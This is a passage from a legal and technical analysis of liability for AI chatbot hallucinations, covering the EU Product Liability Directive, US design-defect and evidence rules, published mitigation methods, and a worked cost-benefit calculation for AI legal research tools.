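Someone who proves one of these can also recover the financial losses that follow from it, such as lost wages, but financial loss alone is not enough. The Directive would therefore not have helped Moffatt, who overpaid for a flight, or Wolf River Electric, which lost contracts, or Walters, whose complaint concerned his reputation. They would have to rely on other national laws, which the Directive leaves in place.

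### When the new rules apply

The Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", so neither the old law nor the new one covered a product launched on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to fix this.

The product's release date determines which law applies, so someone injured in 2028 by a model released in October 2026 would still have to use the 1985 law, which does not mention software. Developers replace their models so often that this will soon matter less, but it may be hard to tell whether an updated model is a new product. The nearest test in the Directive is for a "substantial modification". Where safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment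 did not foresee and creates or increases a danger. An update that only lowers the hallucination rate would probably not qualify.

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must bring into force by 9 December 2026. If a state is late, an injured person there can't enforce the Directive directly against a company, although the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

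National laws can also differ on the state-of-the-art defence. Under the 1985 law, Finland and Luxembourg refused it for all products, and Spain refused it for food and medicines. The European Union lets states keep these exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new exclusion must be proportionate, serve the public interest and apply only to specific categories of product. A state could therefore deny the defence to makers of medical chatbots while its neighbour allowed it.

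### When a model is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the instructions, the foreseeable uses and the needs of the intended users. The Directive sets no acceptable error rate. People are probably not entitled to expect every answer from a general-purpose chatbot to be right, but they can expect much more of a tool sold to nurses for calculating doses. A warning is part of how the developer presents the product, so it can lower what users are entitled to expect. A contract term that excludes liability, however, has no effect against an injured person.

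The claimant has to prove the defect, but the Directive makes this easier than it was for Walters. Once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court makes the same presumption if the harm came from an "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and records of careful testing would be the natural way to do it.

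### The defence in Article 11

Article 11 matters only if the court has found a defect that caused the harm. The developer then has to prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

"Objective" means that the developer's own ignorance is irrelevant. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), which concerned the very similar defence in the 1985 law, the Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced available, as long as it was accessible when the company supplied the product. A developer therefore can't defend itself by saying that it missed a published paper, or that its competitors missed it too.

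The defence also covers only defects that could not have been discovered, so a developer is still liable for a known defect that nobody can fix. White's evidence in *Walters* that checking answers was "not technically feasible" would be irrelevant here.

Under the 1985 law, courts looked only at what people could have known when the company put the product into circulation. The new Directive also counts what people could have learned while the product was still within the manufacturer's control, which includes being able to supply updates. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it at any time, so it has to keep up with research for as long as it offers the service. It is less clear who controls a model that anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma, because Google can publish a new version but can't make people install it.

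A separate defence covers defects that arose after the product's launch. A developer can't use it when the cause was an update within its control, or the lack of an update needed for safety.

### Whether hallucination is too well known for the defence

OpenAI's warnings to users and White's evidence that all the major models hallucinate helped the company win in Georgia. In a European product liability case, the same warnings and evidence would show that people had discovered the problem long before the injury.

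A developer might answer by describing the defect more narrowly, arguing that people knew models make things up but not that this model would give ten times the correct dose of one drug when asked in Portuguese. The English High Court dealt with a comparable argument in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), brought by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The authorities knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. Mr Justice Burton held that once the risk was known, the defence was not available, even if nobody could have found the virus in a particular bag. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 1995 of a mineral-water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack.

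A false answer that nobody could have predicted resembles the infected bag. The English judgment does not bind courts in the EU, but its reasoning fits the new wording as well as the old.

Even the narrow defect is often discoverable. If the wrong dose appears in 1 of every 10,000 conversations about the drug, 30,000 test conversations, which a computer can run quickly, would have a 95% chance of revealing it at least once. Thinking of the right questions is harder, so the defence still has a small role. Suppose a developer gives a chatbot a new kind of long-term memory, and after months of use it starts to mix up family members' medical histories. If nobody had seen such a failure before, and no testing method then available could have revealed it, the first person harmed might lose their claim. The defence would become much weaker once anyone had reported the failure.

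The developer would do better to argue that the product was not defective, because people who know that chatbots make mistakes are not entitled to expect perfect answers. English defamation law may allow a similar argument. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, which summarises the UK taskforce's draft statement, notes that a claimant's damages may be limited if the tool is well known to hallucinate.

Burton rejected this kind of argument for blood because doctors knew about the risk but the public did not. Chatbot users do receive warnings, so the argument is stronger for a developer than it was for the blood authorities. It is still weak if the developer advertised the product as reliable for medical questions, or if the model errs far more often than its users have reason to expect.

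### The American question: was a safer design feasible?

American courts can treat the state of the art as a question about whether harm could have been prevented. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, calls a design defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The New York University clinic recommended a version of this test in *Walters*.

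California gives the plaintiff more help. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), if the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury can consider the severity and likelihood of the harm, and the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. These are much the same factors as in the Hand formula. The test applies only if the court treats the chatbot as a product, which is unsettled, but the feasibility of a safer design matters in an ordinary negligence claim too.

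A pending case could raise these questions about health advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in a California state court. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Because he claims a physical injury, he should have less trouble than Walters showing a loss the law protects against.

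An expert in such a case would have to name a specific mitigation, show that it was available at the time and estimate whether it would have changed the advice. The date can matter. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra dates from 9 July 2026, when the testing company Artificial Analysis published results for it in *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). Someone injured by that model's advice could rely on what researchers and companies had achieved by then, which included published results for four mitigations.

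### Search and retrieval

A model that answers from memory reconstructs facts from patterns in its training data. With retrieval, the system first turns the user's question into a search, finds relevant passages on the web or in a private collection, and adds them to the text the model receives. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its usual name.

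Web search can greatly improve accuracy on factual questions. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o without search. These questions are short and have a single correct answer, which suits a search engine. A person describing vague symptoms over several messages is harder to help, because the system first has to recognise what to search for.

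Retrieval can also make a model worse. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) sorted cases by whether the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question. Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no passages, but 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. Related but incomplete text seems to have made the model answer questions it would otherwise have declined. A developer that adds search should also test how the model responds when the search returns too little information.

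A model can also find the right page and fail to follow it. Wolf River alleges that Google's overview linked to pages that did not mention the lawsuit the overview described. A system that keeps strictly to its sources can instead miss information they contain, as SmartGuideline did with its guidelines.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers often train models by rewarding correct answers. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, guessing is the better strategy because a guess is sometimes right. Abstention training changes the rewards so that abstaining scores better than a wrong answer. In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei and colleagues did this by giving a model separate rewards for correct answers, abstentions and hallucinations. This produced 28.9% fewer hallucinations than ordinary reinforcement learning.

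In 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of two of its small models on SimpleQA without web search. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers, and its accuracy was only two percentage points lower. As a share of the questions not answered correctly, wrong answers fell from 99% to 33%. The two models differ in other ways too, so training to abstain may not account for all of the change.

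The main side effect is that a model may decline questions it could have answered. The size of this trade-off appears in results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is its share of correct answers, then

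c − 0.11 × (1 − c) = 0.54

which gives c ≈ 0.59, and wrong answers to fewer than 5% of the questions. Fable 5.1 thus gave about 9 more correct answers per hundred and 17 more wrong ones. A student preparing for a quiz might prefer Fable 5.1, while someone checking whether two medicines are safe together would have good reason to prefer Carbon. Neither result shows that one developer was careless, because the right balance depends on what users do with the answers.

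Abstaining can also harm people if the model offers nothing else. A user with chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance, even when the model cannot identify the cause. A safer medical system would give that advice without offering a diagnosis.

### Checking claims with a second model

A developer can have a second model check an answer before the user receives it. The system splits the answer into separate claims, compares each one with a document or search results, and removes or rewrites any that lack support. An early version, *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) by Manakul, Liusie and Gales, needed no outside source because it compared several answers from the same model and flagged claims that changed between them. That method can catch a random invention, but it will miss a mistake that the model makes every time.

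Abridge reported in 2025 that, in its own tests, its specialised checker caught 97% of unsupported claims, while GPT-4o caught 82%. Subtle errors can be much harder to find. *FaithBench* (Bao et al., 2025) tested detectors on AI-written summaries chosen because existing detectors disagreed about them. Even the best detectors were right only about half the time, little better than chance.

A checker also removes true statements. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A checker that catches 82% of the false claims removes 41 and leaves 9. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the true claims, it removes about 48 of them. The share of false claims falls from 5% to about 1% of the remaining claims, but the checker has deleted more true claims than false ones. A developer could have the model rewrite the flagged claims instead of deleting them, but users would wait longer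 for an answer.

The two models may share factual errors, particularly if they come from the same developer, so a test of the whole system is better evidence than the checker's score alone.

### Conformal prediction

Unlike these methods, a statistical technique called conformal prediction lets a developer choose an error rate in advance, under certain conditions. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to factual claims.

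Suppose experts have checked every claim in 199 of a model's answers, and the system has given each claim a confidence score. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cutoff that would remove all of its false claims. The developer then sorts the 199 cutoffs from lowest to highest and picks the 180th. If a new question comes from the same source as the old ones, the cutoff its answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 possible positions in the list. If the system deletes every claim that scores below the chosen cutoff, the chance that the new answer still contains a false claim is therefore at most 20 in 200, or 10%.

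In general, with n checked answers and a permitted error rate α, the developer picks the cutoff at position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

Since k cannot be larger than n, α cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). To guarantee an error rate of 1 in 100,000 with this technique, the rate Pieces Technologies advertised for severe hallucinations, a developer would need at least 99,999 checked answers.

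The guarantee may also require deleting much of the answer. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles et al., 2025), however, reached 90% factuality on reasoning problems while keeping at least 80% of the original claims. It also required each remaining step to follow from earlier steps, because deleting a false step can leave the rest of an argument unsupported.

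The 90% is also an average. If four fifths of the questions concern common illnesses and 97% of those answers are free of false claims, the system meets its target even if only 62% of its answers about rare illnesses are free of them. The guarantee would then give patients with rare illnesses little protection. It also stops holding if users start asking different kinds of questions from those in the checked set, so a developer would have to keep collecting and checking new answers.

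By July 2026, search was an ordinary commercial feature, OpenAI had released models that abstained much more often, and Abridge had built claim checking into its product. Conformal prediction had a shorter commercial record. A plaintiff would find it easiest to show that search, abstention or claim checking was feasible, and would then have to address its cost and side effects.

### GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Terra

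OpenAI released a successor to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6.1 Terra, about three and a half months later. Its safety documentation, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 26 October. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, the older model reportedly gave wrong answers to 89.4% of the questions it did not get right, and the newer one to 34.5%. Artificial Analysis' written summary of its results names only the leading models, which include neither Terra, so an expert would need the full results before giving either figure to a court.

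If the figures are right, the improvement is large, but they do not show how many questions either model answered correctly. The table gives three possible results for GPT-5.6 Terra's successor, assuming that Terra got 40 of every 100 questions right.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, if 40% accurate | 40 | 54 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, if 30% accurate | 30 | 24 | 46 |
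| GPT-6.1 Terra, if 40% accurate | 40 | 21 | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, if 50% accurate | 50 | 17 | 33 |

In all three cases the newer model gives less than half as many wrong answers. If its accuracy fell to 30%, however, users would get ten fewer correct answers per hundred. The comparison should also use the same settings for both models, since a model may do better when allowed to reason for longer.

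The plaintiff could point out that the safer model cost no more to use. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* lists a standard price for developers that is half that of GPT-5.6 Terra, and claims "a significant step up on factuality" in a heading. But the price developers pay is not OpenAI's own cost, which includes developing the model. OpenAI could also say that it only learned how to make the improvement after July.

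Developers improve their models so often that an improvement alone can't show that they were careless before. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a model that was replaced within a week. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from 60% to 54%, and accuracy rose by eight percentage points. If every such improvement proved that the developer had been negligent, a developer could avoid liability only by never improving anything. But an improvement doesn't rule out negligence either, since the developer may have had the better method ready and delayed it for no good reason.

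Older evidence would be more useful to the plaintiff. OpenAI's 2025 results showed that one of its small models could decline half of the questions on a test where its predecessor had declined almost none, with little loss of accuracy. The fall from 99% to 33% is about as large as the one reported for Terra, and it came well before July 2026. Because it comes from a different test, it does not prove that the same change would have worked in GPT-5.6 Terra, but it would justify asking OpenAI why the model guessed so often and whether the company had tested a version that guessed less.

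An expert could also test the older model directly, for example by asking GPT-5.6 Terra the same medical questions first in its original form, then with an instruction to abstain when unsure, and then with web search. If the simple instruction removed most of the dangerous answers, that would be much stronger evidence of carelessness than the successor's score.

### Later improvements as evidence

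An American jury may never hear about the successor model, because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using measures taken after an injury to prove negligence or a defect if those measures would have made the injury less likely. The main reason for the rule is to avoid discouraging repairs. If releasing a better model could count as an admission that the developer was careless with the old one, a developer facing a lawsuit might delay the release.

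One exception to the rule lets a plaintiff use a later improvement to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes this. If OpenAI's expert testified, as White did in *Walters*, that a safeguard was "not technically feasible", evidence of a later model with that safeguard could become admissible. White also argued that checking would make ChatGPT less useful. Some courts would not treat that as disputing feasibility, because it concerns whether the precaution was worthwhile. A careful defendant may therefore concede that the safer design was possible and argue only that its drawbacks were too great.

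Whether the rule applies also depends on when the harm occurred. If GPT-5.6 Terra gave someone harmful advice in August 2026, the October model is a later measure and the rule applies. If the harm occurred in November, the successor was already available, and the plaintiff could use it as evidence against a deployer that had kept the older model for medical advice. The deployer might have had a good reason to wait, such as needing time to test the new model, but it would have to explain the delay.

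Federal courts generally do not apply the rule to improvements made by someone other than the defendant, so a plaintiff suing OpenAI could point to a later model from Google. The plaintiff would still have to use that model to show what was possible before the injury, because a technique Google discovered afterwards is weak evidence of what OpenAI should have done.

State courts have their own rules. In negligence cases, California's rule resembles the federal one, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's Supreme Court held that it does not apply to strict product liability. If the pastor's case against OpenAI includes both kinds of claim, the jury might be allowed to consider later improvements to ChatGPT on the strict liability claim but have to ignore them on the negligence claim.

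The European Union limits what a court can conclude from the evidence instead of excluding it. Under Article 7 of the Directive, a product is not defective "for the sole reason" that a better one is or becomes available. A claimant could still present GPT-6.1 Terra's results together with evidence that users were entitled to expect fewer false answers in July.

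## AI legal research tools: a worked cost-benefit calculation

Under the Hand formula, a provider has to adopt a feasible safeguard only if it costs less than the harm it would prevent. Legal research tools, which answer lawyers' questions and cite cases and statutes in support, suit a worked calculation because researchers have measured how often the tools err and lawyers have a professional duty to check what they receive. The result for one safeguard, a second model that checks every authority an answer cites, depends heavily on how many errors the lawyers would have caught anyway.

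### The tools of 2024

By early 2024 LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its rival Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put such claims to the test. The group, most of them at Stanford, registered 202 questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running the tests, so they could not pick questions afterwards according to which ones the tools got wrong. The set contained:

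- 80 general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation;
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the jurisdiction or the date, for example because a later court overruled a case;
- 30 factual questions, such as who wrote an opinion;
- 22 questions with a false premise, including a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with stealing sunlight from solar panels.

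The researchers put these to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, all of which retrieve documents from their owners' databases. For comparison, they also asked OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no database. They graded every answer by hand.

The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Their definition of hallucination is wider than the one behind LexisNexis's slogan, which is true as long as each link leads to a real document. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case.

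| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three legal tools, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was lower largely because it often failed to answer. Direct answers from it and from Westlaw's tool were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's had more room for mistakes. At Lexis+ AI's error rate per word, a 350-word answer would contain a hallucination about 31% of the time, so length explains only part of the gap between Lexis+ AI's 21% and Westlaw's 44%.

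Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions and say their figures do not estimate the error rate in ordinary use. The figures are also out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis released a newer product, Protégé, in January 2025 and that Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August. Both companies disputed the study. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed a lower rate, but LLRX quotes a legal blog's complaint that the companies have not released such data.

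### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI tested ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on about 200 research questions from law firms. It also gave the questions to practising lawyers, who could use any research tool except generative AI. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports overall scores of 74% to 78% for the AI products and 69% for the lawyers. On accuracy, the products scored 78% to 81%, with ChatGPT at 80%. These scores are averages of graders' marks, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that a fifth of the answers contained a hallucination.

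The lawyers' score gives a court the human baseline it would need, but Lexis and Westlaw do not appear in the results. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results published. A court that relied only on published scores would therefore see a selection that makes the market look better than it is.

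Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* tests models on 120 private tasks from Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms. It covers models released as late as November 2026. In a typical task, the model reads a set of contracts and writes a report for lawyers working on an acquisition. Three other models grade the work against a list of criteria, and a further check compares it with the task's documents. Work that contains a material hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, earns no credit, however good the rest is. The table shows four of the leading entries.

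| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max), OpenAI | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max), Meta | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Medium), OpenAI | 8.1% | 90.5% | 0.03 | $2.49 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), Anthropic | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |

Astra for Law had the highest score of any model but still failed about four tasks in five. Hallucinations caused few of those failures, since at a rate of 0.03 per task they could have affected at most about 3% of its tasks. The other tasks failed because the work has to meet every criterion to pass.

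Among the top fifteen entries, Muse Spark met the most criteria but averaged more than one material hallucination per task. GPT-6.2 Astra on its medium setting had about a fiftieth as many and cost less to run. Choosing a model that hallucinates less is therefore a precaution a provider can take. Here its burden would be the lower share of criteria met.

None of these rates can be compared with the 17% for Lexis+ AI. The Harvey check tests the work only against the documents in the task, so a report that describes every contract accurately but misstates the law could still pass.

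### Lawyers' duty to check

American lawyers have to verify what they file. Most states' professional rules require them to be competent and to supervise anyone who helps with their work. In *U.S. v. Farris* (2026), which LLRX quotes, a federal appeals court applied these duties to a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The court held that the lawyer had fallen short by relying on his staff to supervise the work, and that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use".

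Some lawyers do not check AI output. A New York court sanctioned one in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and by October 2025 Vals AI put the number of reported incidents worldwide, including those with wrong legal analysis, at over 370. The count shows that a provider can foresee careless users, but it doesn't show how common they are, because it leaves out errors that lawyers caught and errors that nobody noticed.

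### The calculation

Suppose a provider is deciding whether to add a second model that looks up each authority an answer cites, compares it with the answer's description of it, and withholds the answer if the two don't match. Every input below is an assumption, not a measurement of any product.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Answers in which the check prevents an error | 5% |
| Share of those errors that users would catch themselves | 95% |
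| Loss from an error that nobody catches | $2,000 |
| Cost of running the check | $0.20 per answer |
| Cost of good answers that the check wrongly withholds | $0.30 per answer |

The last figure would be right if, for example, the check withheld one good answer in 100 and the lawyer then spent six minutes, at $300 an hour, finding it another way.

The expected harm that the check prevents is

0.05 × (1 − 0.95) × $2,000 = $5 per answer

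and its total cost is $0.50 per answer. Over a million answers, the check would stop 50,000 errors. Users would have caught 47,500 of these, and the other 2,500 would have cost $5 million. The check costs $500,000, so the Hand formula requires it.

If u is the share of errors that users catch, the check breaks even when

0.05 × (1 − u) × $2,000 = $0.50

which gives u = 99.5%.

| Share of errors users catch | Harm the check prevents, per answer | Cost of the check, per answer | Required? |
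|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20.00 | $0.50 | Yes |
| 95% | $5.00 | $0.50 | Yes |
| 99% | $1.00 | $0.50 | Yes |
| 99.5% | $0.50 | $0.50 | Break-even |
| 99.9% | $0.10 | $0.50 | No |

The tool has the same hallucination rate in every row, but a provider that sold it without the check would be careless if the users catch 95% of errors and not if they catch 99.9%. Magesh and colleagues, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis all graded the answers themselves, and none measured how many errors a working lawyer would catch.

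A provider could measure how often users catch errors by planting errors in answers and giving those answers to practising lawyers. By the 3/n rule, showing that users catch more than 99.5% of errors would take about 600 planted errors, all of them caught. The lawyers should work under their usual time pressure and not know which answers contain errors, because people who expect a test check more carefully.

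### Which errors the users miss

The 95% is an average, and the value of the check depends on whether it catches the errors that users miss. Suppose that four fifths of the errors are invented cases, which users catch 99.75% of the time because a search for the case finds nothing. The other fifth are real cases that the answer misdescribes, and users catch 76% of those. The overall rate is still 95%. But a check that only confirmed that each case exists would prevent just 20 cents of harm per answer:

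0.04 × 0.0025 × $2,000 = $0.20

Comparing the answer with the text of the case would prevent the other $4.80. A provider that advertised "hallucination-free" links would have addressed the errors its customers were already good at finding.

The 2024 tools often made the harder kind of error. Westlaw's tool described one Supreme Court decision as holding the opposite of what it held, and Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law while citing the case that overruled it. Magesh and colleagues estimated the causes of each tool's hallucinations, some of which had more than one. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the tool had found relevant documents but misread them. A second model that reread those documents would have had a fair chance of noticing the error. For Lexis+ AI, the most common cause, at 47%, was retrieving the wrong documents. A checker that looked only at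 the cited case could miss a better authority that the answer should have used.

Checking every citation also misses claims that have no citation. The researchers saw Westlaw's tool repeatedly state propositions from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspected that the system removed citations to cases Westlaw had flagged as bad law but kept the propositions. The second model would also have to treat an unsupported legal claim as a failure, which would make it withhold more good answers.

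The $2,000 loss also assumes that somebody relies on every uncaught error. Lawyers ask many questions to get started, and if only one answer in ten ends up in advice or a court filing, the benefit of the check falls from $5 to $0.50, which equals its cost. The provider could then run the check only when a lawyer copies an answer into a document, which would keep nearly all of the benefit for about a tenth of the cost.

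Finally, users may check less once they know that a model has checked already. Suppose that 6% of answers contain an error before the check and 1% after it. With users catching 95%, the expected loss falls from $6 per answer to $1. If users relax and catch only 70% of what remains, the loss is

0.01 × 0.30 × $2,000 = $6

and the check has achieved nothing. A provider should therefore measure users' catch rate with the check switched on as well as off, and be careful how it advertises the feature.

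### Who can prevent the harm more cheaply

The law and economics scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. Providers and lawyers can each argue that the other is the one who can do so.

A provider can argue that lawyers already have to read the authorities they cite, and that courts hold them responsible for every citation, as in *Farris*. Unlike the provider, who sees only a question, the lawyer knows the client's case and which answers matter, and can spend an hour on the one that decides an appeal and no time on the rest. A second duty on the provider might therefore duplicate the lawyer's work.

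The lawyer replies that the provider can build one check for all its customers and already owns the database and the records of which cases later courts overruled. Lawyers have to repeat the work by hand for each answer. Magesh and colleagues point out that a lawyer who verifies every proposition loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save, while one who doesn't may breach professional duties. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the large firm Paul Weiss tested a legal AI product for nearly a year and a half without producing "hard metrics", because checking its output took so much work that any efficiency gain was difficult to measure.

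Under the assumed numbers, both the lawyer and the provider should probably take care, but the provider can catch the last few percent of errors for less money. Without the second model, 6% of answers contain an error, and a lawyer who catches 95% of those errors instead of none saves $114 per answer. That pays for about 23 minutes at $300 an hour, so not checking at all would be unreasonable. Catching 99.5% instead of 95% saves only another $5.40, or about one minute of the lawyer's time, and reading a judgment closely enough to spot a subtle misstatement usually takes longer than that. The provider's check stops most of those remaining errors for 50 cents.

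The provider's care also changes how much care is reasonable for the user. If the second model cuts the error rate to 1%, the lawyer's own checking is worth $19 per answer, or less than four minutes of the lawyer's time. The professional rules don't reduce the lawyer's duty to check when the tool is more accurate. One reason is that a false citation can mislead a court and harm the other side, and the $2,000 may not include either harm.

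A court would then have to decide how well the formula should assume lawyers check. A provider will propose a careful lawyer who reads everything and catches 99.9% of errors, which would make the provider's own check unnecessary, while a claimant will propose the rate lawyers actually achieve. The claimant has the better argument, because negligence law generally expects people to guard against foreseeable carelessness by others, and reports of lawyers failing to check have been frequent since 2023. The UK taskforce took a similar view of software for radiologists when it made the maker's duty depend partly on whether users would find errors hard to detect.

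The injured person is often the lawyer's client, who may lose a motion because of a misdescribed case and had no opportunity to check it. The client can sue the lawyer, who clearly owes them a duty, and the lawyer may try to recover from the provider under their contract. If the client sued the provider directly in negligence, the claim would face the usual obstacle to recovering purely financial losses.

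People without lawyers are in a weaker position because they can sue only the provider and may not know how to tell a court's ruling from one side's argument. In November 2026 Stanford HAI reported research by Daniel Ho, who also worked on the 2024 tests, on civil lawsuits filed that year in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties. Excluding debt collection cases, more than a third showed signs of AI use. If a tool is open to the public, the relevant catch rate may be far below 95%, which would strengthen the case for the provider's check.

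### Falling prices

The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). They priced the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

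Falling prices can quickly turn an optional precaution into a required one. Suppose the second model had cost $10 per answer to run. With a benefit of $5, a reasonable provider would have left it out. If the price fell 13-fold per year, the total cost, including the 30 cents for withheld answers, would drop below $5 in less than four months. A provider that did the calculation correctly but never repeated it could be negligent before the end of the year.

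Falling computing prices make much less difference to a check that is already cheap. After one year, the running cost would fall from $0.20 to about $0.015, but the $0.30 cost of withholding good answers would stay the same because it comes from lawyers' time. The total would drop from $0.50 to about $0.32, and the break-even catch rate would rise only from 99.5% to 99.7%. Even free computing would not raise that rate above 99.7% unless the checker also made fewer false alarms.

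The 13-fold figure comes from mathematics, science and games such as chess, so it may not hold for reading judgments. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one earlier estimate of about 3-fold a year on a mathematics competition and others of up to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. At 3-fold, the $10 check would take about eight months to become worthwhile instead of under four. An expert would do better to work out when the check became worthwhile from the actual prices of models that can do the job.

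### When nobody knows the inputs

A court would find it hard to put figures into the Hand formula for a legal research tool. The provider's price list gives the running cost, and a test with and without the second model would show how many errors that model prevents and how many good answers it withholds. The catch rate and the average loss are much harder to obtain, because lawyers have little reason to report the mistakes they almost filed, and many losses never become public.

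Modest disagreements about each input compound because the inputs are multiplied together. Suppose the provider's expert says that the check prevents errors in 1% of answers, that users miss 0.5% of those errors and that each missed error costs $500. The benefit is 2.5 cents per answer (0.01 × 0.005 × $500).

The claimant's expert estimates 10%, 10% and $10,000, which multiply to $100. The two results differ by a factor of 4,000, and the 50-cent cost lies between them. A jury would have little basis for choosing between the two.

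Strict liability would avoid this problem. If the provider had to pay for every loss its tool's hallucinations caused, it would do the calculation itself, with its own data. On the assumed figures, it would pay $6 per answer in compensation without the second model, and $1.50 with it ($1 in compensation and $0.50 for the check). It would therefore add the check, and no court would need to know the catch rate. The provider would also have a reason to run the experiment with planted errors, which under a negligence rule might only produce evidence against it.

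One objection is that users who expect full compensation would stop checking. The usual remedy is to reduce a careless user's damages, but the court then has to judge the user's care, which brings back some of the difficult inputs. The reduction would matter less for clients and other people who had no chance to check.

A court would also still have to decide whether an answer was wrong. In the 2024 tests, another expert independently graded 48 of the answers using the same written definition and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time. Paid experts on opposite sides of a case would probably disagree more often.

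Strict liability could also discourage tools that outperform the alternative, as Ramakrishnan worries it could with medical chatbots. In the Vals AI test, the AI products outscored the lawyers. If providers paid for every error while lawyers paid only for careless ones, some clients might end up using the less accurate source because it was cheaper to insure.

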